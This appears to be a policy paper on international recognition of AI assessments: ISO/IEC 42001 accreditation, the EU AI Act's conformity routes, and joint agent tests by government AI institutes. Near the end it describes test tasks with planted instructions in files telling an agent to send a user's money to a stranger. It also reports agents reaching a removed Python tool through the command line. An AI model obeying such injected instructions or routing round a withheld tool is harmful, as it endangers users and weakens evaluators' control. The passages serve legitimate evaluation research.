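| International arrangement | Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated | That its member accreditation bodies do their work reliably |

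The third link now exists in many countries. Singapore's programme started on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme (AIMS)* (2025). Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (2025) reports that Canada's national standards council has accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory. The UK's accreditation service has finished its pilot and takes applications as normal, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Certifiers can also work outside the country that accredited them. For example, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand accredited Intertek to certify companies around the world (Intertek, 2025).

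Until 1 January 2026, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the international recognition arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) then replaced both, as it announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). It has its own recognition arrangement, and UKAS sums up the principle behind it as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The Singapore Accreditation Council is a full member, according to its *SAC Maintains Full Recognition Following Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch* (2026).

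The international arrangement for recognising accreditation bodies doesn't seem to cover ISO/IEC 42001 specifically yet. IAF's *Scopes* explains that the old IAF arrangement recognised these bodies at two levels. Under a main scope, such as management system certification in general, certificates from different countries are "equally reliable" because the certifiers follow the same rules. Under a sub-scope for a particular standard, they are "equivalent" because the certified companies also meet the same requirements. ISO/IEC 27001 had a sub-scope, but the IAF's last list had none for ISO/IEC 42001 and didn't include ISO/IEC 42006 among the rules for certifiers. The IAF then recommended that its successor recognise the schemes that the old arrangement covered on 31 December 2025, which wouldn't have added AI management.

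The new organisation could have added the standard during 2026, but there is some evidence that it hadn't by the summer. *International Recognition*, a list from the US accreditation body ANAB that carried notices from July 2026, named each standard for which ANAB had international recognition, from food safety to anti-bribery. ISO/IEC 42001 was not among them, although ANAB does accredit certifiers for it. The list from EA, the European association of accreditation bodies, gives only the main scopes of the new arrangement, as does the Czech accreditation institute's certificate in Global ACI's *Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026). Neither mentions ISO 9001, which had long been a sub-scope, so the absence of ISO/IEC 42001 from them is little evidence that it hadn't been added.

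Recognition is further along in the Asia-Pacific region. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), a regional group of accreditation bodies, had endorsed both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 by September 2025 (APAC, 2025), and its recognised scopes include AI management systems (APAC, 2026). Members don't automatically receive recognition for this scope. ANAB has also signed the regional arrangement, but AI isn't among the ten management system schemes for which it reports regional recognition. The Singapore company should therefore ask whether the body that accredited its certifier is recognised for AI management systems.

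None of this suggests that accreditation bodies doubt ISO/IEC 42001, which was only two years old when the IAF closed. In December 2024, IAF members voted to admit the standards on anti-bribery and compliance management, which ISO had published eight and three years earlier, respectively.

The gap could still matter to a buyer. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (April 2026) suggests a clause for laws and tenders that would require certificates from bodies whose accreditor has signed the international arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". An Australian agency might put this clause in a tender for a customer service agent and ask for ISO/IEC 42001. It would then have to decide whether the clause required recognition for that particular standard, in which case a certificate from Singapore might fail, or only for management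 systems in general, in which case the certificate might pass.

Even full recognition wouldn't oblige a government to accept a certificate, because the signatories are accreditation bodies. The Global ACI certificate says they agree to abide by the terms "to the best of our ability". For telecoms equipment, by contrast, the importing economy's regulator makes the commitment. Certifiers also seem to find that one accreditation isn't always enough. By March 2026, BSI had obtained three for ISO/IEC 42001, from the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (BSI, 2026). This may be partly for marketing, since customers like to see a name they know.

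### What governments do with the standard

Most official support for ISO/IEC 42001 so far consists of adopting the text. Australia adopted it in February 2024, according to Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it that July "without deviations". Japan has published a translation as a national standard, which its certification scheme uses, according to isms.jp's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*. iTeh's catalogue entry for *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) shows that a European version came out in 2026, though adoption alone gives it no special standing under the EU AI Act. The Singapore company can therefore prepare one set of documents for all these countries. However, adoption doesn't require anyone to use the standard or any regulator to accept a certificate.

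Colorado went further in its 2024 AI Act. The act required companies using high-risk AI to run a risk management programme, and named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF as benchmarks for judging whether the programme was reasonable. This gave the standard some legal weight, but a company didn't need a certificate, and having one wouldn't have proved that its programme was reasonable. The act mainly covered decisions such as hiring and lending, so a refund agent would probably have fallen outside it. Legislators later postponed the act, so it is better evidence of how a government can use the standard than of what companies must do now.

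Few governments, if any, appear to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of their own assessment of an AI system. In terms of the five degrees of connection, countries have a common standard, and their accreditation bodies have a partial agreement on accepting certificates, but most regulators have not joined that agreement for AI. For now, the certificate is probably more useful with private customers, who can accept whatever evidence they like.

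### Two certified companies with different agents

Suppose the Singapore company and a competitor both hold valid certificates and each handle 10,000 complaints a month. The Singapore company's agent only drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, and the company's target is at most 1 wrongful refund per 1,000 complaints. The competitor's agent pays refunds of up to $200 without approval, and the competitor tolerates 20 wrongful refunds per 1,000 complaints because it wants to answer customers quickly. If each just meets its target, the Singapore company makes 10 wrongful refunds a month and the competitor makes 200, which could cost the competitor up to $40,000.

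Both can pass the audit. The auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and whether it has met its own objectives. They can object if the competitor's risk assessment ignores fraud or if nobody measures wrongful refunds. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate and has no rule on how much an agent may pay without approval, so the auditors can't fail the competitor simply for accepting more risk. Sartoretto likewise describes the standard as requiring policies, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool".

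A company may not need much experience with its agent to get certified. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* advises that a new organisation may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational if it can show that its procedures and governance are in place. Stage 2 should still require some evidence that people follow the procedures, but a few weeks of pilot records are little help in predicting how the agent will treat customers in its second year.

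There are good reasons to leave the limits to companies. An acceptable error rate for a refund agent would be too high for an agent that orders medicines, and one standard has to cover both. Countries also disagree about values. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that matters such as fairness are hard to codify across different legal systems through standards procedures. For instance, Singapore and Germany could differ on whether an agent may treat a customer with many past complaints more suspiciously.

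Defenders of the standard can also argue that a company's processes are the only part of the system that stays the same. Bissell and Kolberg (2024), writing for the US accreditation body in *ISO/IEC 42001*, praise the standard as adaptable and as bridging the gap between fast-moving technology and ethical oversight. A model update can make a laboratory's report on the refund agent out of date, but the company's procedure for retesting after every update still applies and will show whether the new version grants too many refunds. A retailer signing a two-year contract has more reason to care about that procedure than about an old test result.

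This argument is strong, and it also explains why certificates are accepted across borders more easily than test reports. Like a router and unlike an agent, a management system changes little between assessments. But the certificate is portable because it covers the management system rather than the agent, so it provides little information about the agent.

The argument also depends on the procedure being good and the company following it all year. Auditors visit about once a year and check samples. If the developer updates the model every month, about a dozen versions could be released and replaced between visits. The company has to report major changes to its management system, but a new model version may not count as a major change if the procedures stay the same. The retailer also can't learn from the certificate what the retesting procedure is, whether it uses 20 complaints or the roughly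 300 needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, or what the last test found.

The existing rules offer a partial solution. The standard lets a company design its own controls, and under ISO/IEC 42006, in NABCB's version, the auditors may compare controls beyond those in Annex A. The Singapore company could therefore write one control to block payments above $200 in software and another to run 300 test complaints after each model update. It would list both in its statement of applicability, and the auditors would check that it applies them. If the company gave retailers this statement and the latest test results, they would learn how the agent performs now and whether anyone is likely to notice when its performance changes. A foreign regulator could use the same two documents, but it would be relying mainly on them and treating the certificate as a reason to believe them.

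### Scope, uptake and audit quality in practice

A buyer who wants to know whether a certificate covers agents has to find its scope, and companies' public pages don't always help. Genesys sells customer service software, a business close to that of the refund agent. Its page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* gives the "territorial applicability/relevance" of its certification as "Global", and describes certification as demonstrating that Genesys applies the standard's principles and controls. A retailer can't tell from either statement whether the agents it might buy are in scope. "Global" could also mislead a reader into thinking that governments everywhere accept the certificate.

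Under the general rules that NABCB reproduces, the certificate itself must identify the activities, products and services it covers, without being misleading or ambiguous. The rules normally require the certifier to give the scope of a client's certificate to anyone who asks, so the retailer can ask the certifier whether the scope includes the refund agent. The retailer would also want to see the statement of applicability, which it will probably have to get from the company.

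Few companies seem to hold certificates yet. In April 2026, when BSI announced a certificate for WPH Digital, it wrote that "only a small number of organizations" had obtained certification. A month earlier, it had described demand for accredited AI audits as growing rapidly. BSI sells these audits and gave no figures for either statement.

There is also little direct evidence on how good the audits are. In *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warned in November 2025 of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI had a commercial reason to say so, as one of the first accredited certifiers, but a company can buy a certificate from a body that no accreditor has checked, and a retailer abroad may see little difference between that certificate and an accredited one.

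Accredited auditors are new to the subject too. According to NABCB, ISO/IEC 42006 requires an auditor to have at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI systems, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. The team leader should normally have taken part in three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but until 2027 three information security audits are accepted instead. This is sensible while hardly anyone has done an AI audit, but some of the first teams will know more about access controls and backups than about why a language model makes a bad decision.

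Certificates issued before July 2025 give even less assurance, because ISO/IEC 42006 didn't yet exist. Singapore's accreditation programme had already been running for five months by then. Europe had not yet adopted ISO/IEC 42006 in autumn 2026, when CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment until 10 October. A retailer comparing two certificates should check their dates as well as their scopes.

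### ISO/IEC work on agents

An international standard for agents could fill part of the gap by specifying, for example, how to record an agent's permissions or test it after a model update. Certifiers don't seem to have such a standard yet. According to UKAS, the UK's accreditation programme combines ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and the general rules for certifiers. None of these standards is specific to agents.

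In April 2024, the ISO/IEC committee responsible for AI agreed to register a preliminary project for guidelines on auditing management systems based on ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Preliminary projects are the earliest stage of ISO's process, before members vote on a formal proposal. The guidelines could make audits more consistent across countries, but they would still cover only management systems.

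The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that also writes standards, is working more directly on agents. On 30 July 2026, its security study group approved a message telling SC 42 and the ISO/IEC committee on information security about the group's programme of standards on the security and trustworthiness of agents. The group also invited them to take part in a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents. These contacts don't show that either committee has an agent project of its own. If the ITU and ISO/IEC wrote separate agent standards, companies would need another crosswalk.

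## The EU AI Act and assessments made outside the EU

NIST's framework, AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding law. A company that sells a high-risk agent in Europe without the required conformity assessment risks a fine, whatever certificates it holds elsewhere. The Act has a narrow procedure for accepting foreign assessors. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers assess their own systems, so no outside body issues a certificate that another country could recognise.

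### When an agent is high-risk

Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Singapore company therefore has to comply once it sells the refund agent to a retailer in Lyon, even if all its staff and servers stay in Singapore. For a high-risk system, it would also have to appoint a representative in the EU to keep the documents and deal with regulators.

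The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent usually involves both, so the US developer is responsible for the model and the Singapore company for the system built on top of it. The developer has heavier duties if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, and the Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for that designation.

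The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because retail refunds aren't among the high-risk uses the Act lists, so it would not need a conformity assessment. The company still has to follow the Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation. Since August 2026 it has also had to design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with an AI.

A change of purpose could make the agent high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A version that ranks job applicants for a retailer would be high-risk. So would a telephone version that judges callers' anger from their voices, because the list includes emotion recognition based on biometric data. An agent whose use is not listed is still high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside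 assessment.

The Act makes an exception for systems that fall within a listed area but pose no significant risk. An agent that only books interview rooms might qualify. The company would have to document its reasoning before selling the agent and register the agent in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

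The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should give more detail. They cover "complex or agentic systems", according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June. Since classification depends on what a system is for, a company shouldn't be able to avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent score applicants and another reject them.

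A retailer might also repurpose the refund agent for hiring without asking the Singapore company. The retailer would then become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the Singapore company would have to give the retailer technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless the company had clearly specified that nobody may turn the agent into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably put such a clause in their contracts.

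The Omnibus also addresses the problem that assessors may have little access to third-party models. The provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. An assessor in Singapore has no comparable legal support when asking an American developer for information.

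### Who carries out the assessment

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, Article 43 requires the provider to follow a procedure called internal control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*, paragraph 2). The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then examines its technical documentation to see whether the agent meets the requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale match the documentation. If everything is in order, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

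A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out assessments under the Act. Only some of the Act's assessment routes involve one.

| Version of the agent | Who assesses it | What the assessment produces |
|---|---|---|
| Pays refunds on written complaints | Nobody, because it isn't high-risk | Nothing |
| Ranks job applicants | The Singapore company | The company's own declaration |
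| Judges callers' emotions from their voices | The company, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | The company's declaration, with a certificate if a notified body took part |
| Acts as a safety component in a medical device | Whoever the medical device rules require | The documents those rules require, extended to the AI Act's requirements |

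Internal control allows the company to use foreign evidence. The Act requires the company to define metrics and thresholds in advance and test a high-risk agent against them, but it doesn't require a European laboratory to run the tests. The company could include a Singaporean laboratory's report on 300 invented job applications in its technical documentation, and no government would have to recognise the laboratory first. However, the company would rely on the report at its own risk, because a European regulator that later investigated the agent could decide that the tests were too easy or the threshold too generous.

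The lack of a certificate matters more when an EU company sells abroad. Suppose a French company has taken its hiring agent through internal control and wants to sell it in Singapore. It can show IMDA a declaration that it wrote itself, but it has no assessor's certificate for Singapore to accept, even if Singapore trusts European assessors completely.

The telephone version is different because it falls under biometrics, the remaining area in Annex III. The company may assess this version internally only if it has applied harmonised standards or, failing those, common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself. The company must go to a notified body if neither kind of document is available, if it has applied the standard only partly or not at all, if common specifications exist but it has not applied them, or if the standard was published with a restriction. In the last case,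 the notified body assesses the restricted part.

A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can ask for further tests. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. The Singapore company doesn't have the parameters, so it would depend on its agreement with the US developer to provide that access. The assessment goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and the resulting certificate lasts up to four years for a system in Annex III.

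The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, whichever assessment route it used. This generally means a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the agent's purpose. A company that expects a new model version every month therefore has good reason to use its original documentation to describe these updates and how it will test them. The Act allows an agent to change more than a certificate tied to one tested sample would, though nobody yet knows how much change regulators will treat as foreseen.

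The Omnibus lists codes that specify which kinds of system each notified body may assess. A body assessing the telephone agent would need the code for emotion recognition and at least one for the underlying technology. One technology code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both descriptions, although the wording of the second suggests that it should apply only when no other code does. Any agreement to recognise foreign bodies would need to settle which code, and therefore which competence, an agent requires.

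Who supervises the assessment also depends on who owns the model. If the US developer sold its own telephone agent, the Commission's AI Office would generally be responsible for any outside assessment and would have a notified body carry it out on the Commission's behalf. The Singapore company uses someone else's model, so it would normally choose its own notified body.

When an agent is part of a regulated product, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in that product's law. Including AI doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside body. But if the product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, a manufacturer that chooses this option must also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Machinery, which might include a shop robot, now follows a separate path because the Omnibus moved its AI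 requirements into the machinery rules.

### Assessors outside the EU

Article 39 is the closest the Act comes to the mutual recognition arrangements for routers. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 39*, a body from outside the EU may be authorised to do a notified body's work if its country has concluded an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance".

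The equivalence here is between assessors rather than laws. A Singaporean body authorised in this way would assess the telephone agent against the AI Act, and it would not matter whether the agent followed IMDA's framework. This is the fourth of the five degrees of connection, in which a country accepts certificates from foreign bodies showing that its own rules have been met.

Recital 127, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces, presents this as a way to honour the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. Under the recital, the Commission should also pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries, but the wording, "actively explore", sets no deadline.

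The EU has long had mutual recognition agreements with the United States, Japan and Canada, among others. They predate the AI Act and list the product sectors they cover. An American laboratory's right to test radio equipment for the European market doesn't extend to assessing AI agents. To allow that, the EU and the United States would have to cover assessments under the AI Act explicitly, in a new agreement or an amendment to the existing one.

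The EU's digital trade agreements, such as the one it signed with Singapore in May 2025, mostly cover matters such as data flows and electronic contracts. A promise in such an agreement to cooperate on AI standards could bring the two sides' requirements closer over time. But it wouldn't let a Singaporean body act as a notified body, because Article 39 requires an agreement to recognise assessments. It also wouldn't give IMDA's framework any standing under the Act.

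Even a generous agreement would help relatively few agents. The company's hiring agent doesn't need a notified body, so a Singaporean one would be of no use to it. The telephone agent would benefit, as might some agents inside products. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements for assessment bodies. Negotiators would therefore have to decide which procedures and which bodies an agreement covers.

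A foreign laboratory can also contribute without any agreement. A European notified body may subcontract specific tasks with the provider's consent. It must check that the subcontractor meets the Act's requirements, and it remains fully responsible for the work. For instance, a notified body in Munich could have a laboratory in Singapore play several hundred recorded calls to the telephone agent. A European laboratory would then not have to repeat the tests, but the Munich body would still issue the certificate.

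The EU accepts equivalence between its own laws. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where certain EU product laws provide the same or a higher level of protection, and must specify these cases by August 2027. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Neither provision covers the laws of other countries.

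### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system has to allow effective human oversight, but the law can't specify how many seconds a recruiter should spend reading an agent's recommendation. European standards are meant to fill in such details. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards and, if satisfied with them, cites them in the EU's Official Journal.

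Under Article 40, a standard gains legal effect when it is cited. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that systems conforming to a cited standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers, though a regulator can still show that an agent breaks the law. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses its own method has to justify it, and for a biometric system it also loses the option of internal control.

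The first of these standards is EN 18286, on quality management systems, which was called prEN 18286 as a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The standard became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

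EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Under the standardisation request, the presumption of conformity applies to Articles 9 to 15, which cover the system itself, including its accuracy and human oversight. A provider of a hiring agent can therefore follow EN 18286 to show that it is well organised, but it still needs other evidence that the agent treats applicants fairly.

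Standards on those other subjects are less advanced. For example, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) still listed the cybersecurity standard as a draft in July 2026. If the high-risk rules applied today, the company would probably have to take its telephone agent to a notified body, because it couldn't apply harmonised standards for all the requirements.

The EU could in principle have used ISO/IEC 42001 instead of a new quality management standard. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard was "not fully aligned" with the final text of the Act. The EU therefore left it out of the harmonisation process and had a separate standard written. Without citation in the Official Journal, the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity.

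The two standards differ most in who decides what counts as good enough. ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves this to the company, while EN 18286, as Smith describes the draft, defines quality as compliance with the Act's obligations. The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) lists an annex on estimating risk and impact on affected persons, who in the case of a hiring agent are the applicants. The provider can't accept a high rate of unfair rejections just because the retailer saves money on recruiters.

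Article 17 also requires the company to have a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities, and a system for monitoring the agent after sale. These matter mainly to regulators. An ISO/IEC 42001 system might contain all of them, but a company can get certified without designing them around EU law.

Much of the work still carries over. The draft of EN 18286 had one annex pairing it with ISO 9001 and another with ISO/IEC 42001, and the law firm CMS concluded in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that most organisations could "adapt rather than rebuild". The Singapore company could probably reuse its AI policy, division of responsibilities and supplier controls. But such an annex is in effect another crosswalk, so it doesn't establish that these documents satisfy the Act, and neither does the company's ISO certificate.

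### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them less than a month before. Their two main reasons were that the standards and other guidance were late and that the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, which cover the hiring and telephone agents, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for regulated products, which cover an agent in a medical device, apply from 2 August 2028.

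Notified bodies already designated under certain product laws may for now assess AI in those products, if authorities have checked some aspects of their competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This arrangement should reduce the risk of a shortage of assessors when the product rules start. It will not help with biometric systems such as the telephone agent, which will need to be assessed by bodies designated under the Act.

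The postponement also affects agents already on sale. A high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore launch its hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without an assessment. But agents rarely stay the same for long, and replacing the underlying model, or letting the agent reject applicants itself where it used to make recommendations, could well be a significant design change. The exemption will probably help providers of agents less than providers of software they seldom update.

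The Commission may yet add something specific to agents. It calls its current views on agents "only preliminary", and a recent call for tenders on AI safety includes work on evaluating their safety and security. The AI Office also takes part in joint tests with other governments. None of this has changed the conformity routes so far.

### The arguments over separate European standards

Supporters of European standards argue that a law protecting health, safety and fundamental rights needs standards written for that purpose. They say a general management standard leaves too much to the company, including how much error to tolerate, and people whom an agent unfairly rejects have no say in that decision. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) links EN 18286 to stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The European consumer organisation ANEC took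 part in the drafting from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. CEN-CENELEC adds that harmonised standards give companies legal certainty, which ISO/IEC 42001 can't offer in Europe.

How well the standards protect people depends on who writes them. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the organisations drafting the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If outsiders can't follow how experts turned a right against discrimination into a testing procedure, they will find it harder to check whether the standard protects that right.

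The argument against separate standards is that they raise costs. A company that has paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit must also compare its system with EN 18286, fill the gaps and keep both sets of documents up to date. The second set may be of little use outside Europe, where regulators have no reason to ask for it. The burden is heaviest for small companies, because the comparison takes about as much work for a company with one agent as for one with 50.

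EU legislators have accepted part of this argument. The Omnibus describes the burden of complying with the Act as "heavier than expected" and attributes this partly to late standards. It also directs the Commission to request standards that would let companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together, without repeating tests and paperwork. This would cut duplication within the EU, but companies would still have to reconcile European standards with international ones.

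The case for a separate standard is strongest where the requirements of the Act and ISO/IEC 42001 differ, for example on whose risks count and what a provider must report to authorities. It is weaker in areas such as document control, staff training and internal audits, where a company can follow much the same procedures under either standard. The EU could keep its own requirements and still accept evidence from an accredited ISO audit on those shared parts, which would save companies money without lowering protection. A company can already ask one auditor to check both standards in the same visit, but the Act gives the ISO findings no formal weight.

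The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology, welcomed the proposal in October. Until legislators adopt it, the Commission will continue to request AI standards under the 2012 law.

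## Joint tests of AI agents by government institutes

The EU AI Act is fairly clear about who may assess a high-risk agent but much less clear about how to test one. Government institutes in ten jurisdictions have worked together on test methods since 2024. If laboratories in Singapore and Seoul could run the same test on the refund agent and get similar results, each government would have a good reason to rely on the other's report. When the two countries' institutes tried something similar, they got quite different results.

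### The network and its first two exercises

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the institutes' network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, a news item from the civil society project CADE, links the new name to an emphasis on rigorous and comparable measurement and reports that the UK now coordinates the network. Most of the institutes do research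 and give advice, though the EU's representative, the AI Office, also enforces parts of the AI Act.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first joint exercise, a pilot in autumn 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave several public tests to the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. On school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 percent and the US 96.4 percent. The three teams then compared code and transcripts, and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore measured 96.2 percent. The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safety in conversation in languages including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine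 participants, not including the US.

### How the third exercise worked

The third exercise was the network's largest and the first to test agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the US took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

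For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes took tasks from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten more tasks. Each task came with simulated tools, such as an email program that doesn't send anything. The 156 tasks in each language put the agent in three kinds of situation.

| Situation | Tasks | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history | 93 | The agent refuses outright |
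| The user's request is harmless, but a file the agent reads contains a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger | 38 | The agent does not follow the planted instruction and does not refuse the user's request |
| The request is harmless but unclear or risky, such as posting tweets from a file when one contains a password | 25 | The agent does the task without harm, or asks for clarification |

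Canada translated the tasks and tools into Farsi and Telugu, France into French, Singapore into Hindi, Japan into Japanese, Kenya into Kiswahili, Korea into Korean and Australia into Mandarin Chinese. Singapore then used its Moonshot testing platform to run two agents on all nine language versions, including the English original. Model A was a larger model with closed weights and Model B a smaller one with open weights, but the institutes did not name them. Each agent attempted each task once per language, making about 2,800 runs. Two other language models and people who spoke the language judged every transcript, and the published pass rates use the human judgments.

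Model A passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks, ranging from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. Model B averaged 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35 percent. In the earlier exercise on conversation, the best results were around 99 percent, and even the weakest category had a higher pass rate than either agent did in any language. The two exercises used different models and topics, so Seah and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that agents are harder to make safe.

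A low pass rate can also include failures that did no harm. In English, the agent failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks because it couldn't carry them out. An agent that never manages to post the tweets gets the same mark as one that posts the password, although only the second would be dangerous for a retailer to use.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested agents built on two open models, labelled E and F. The agents had to find hidden strings of text by decoding files or breaking into simulated systems. The teams used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In the standard set-up, agents had ten attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time. Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse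 the results.

The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting did. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5 percent of the Intercode tasks and 10.5 percent of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5 and 8.2 percent. Two governments could therefore test the same agent on different benchmarks, and one could report that it solved two-thirds of hacking tasks while the other reported one-tenth.

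### Why two laboratories get different results

Laboratories that agree on a benchmark still have to write the instructions that go with it. In the pilot, the American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its prompt for a reading test. It measured a score of 82.7, while the British institute, which gave only basic instructions, measured 73.3. Prompts mattered less in the cybersecurity strand. Model F's score on Intercode fell from 56.5 to 50.8 percent when the prompt included a worked example, but a statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from changing prompts. Differences in wording between two laboratories may therefore affect results on one test and not on another, and the laboratories won't know which until they have tried both wordings.

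The tools an agent can use are another source of disagreement. When the researchers removed the tool for running Python programs, they left Python installed, and the agents often found that they could start it from the command line. But token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A laboratory with a smaller budget might have stopped many of these runs and recorded them as failures.

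The tests were sometimes faulty. Both agents failed one Intercode task on all ten attempts. At least one attempt failed because the test machine couldn't find the address of a file on the internet, though the researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults with files, connections or software in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. The tasks could be solved by other routes, which a better agent might have found. Even so, a second laboratory testing the same agent with a working internet connection could easily find it more capable.

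Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. On Intercode, Model E tried far more varied actions as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, but its average score fell by 39 percent. Model F changed little, perhaps because two other settings already stopped it from choosing unlikely words. Laboratories that agree on a temperature therefore have to agree on these settings too. In the fraud and leakage strand, Korea ran Model A at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, five times each, and found no significant difference.

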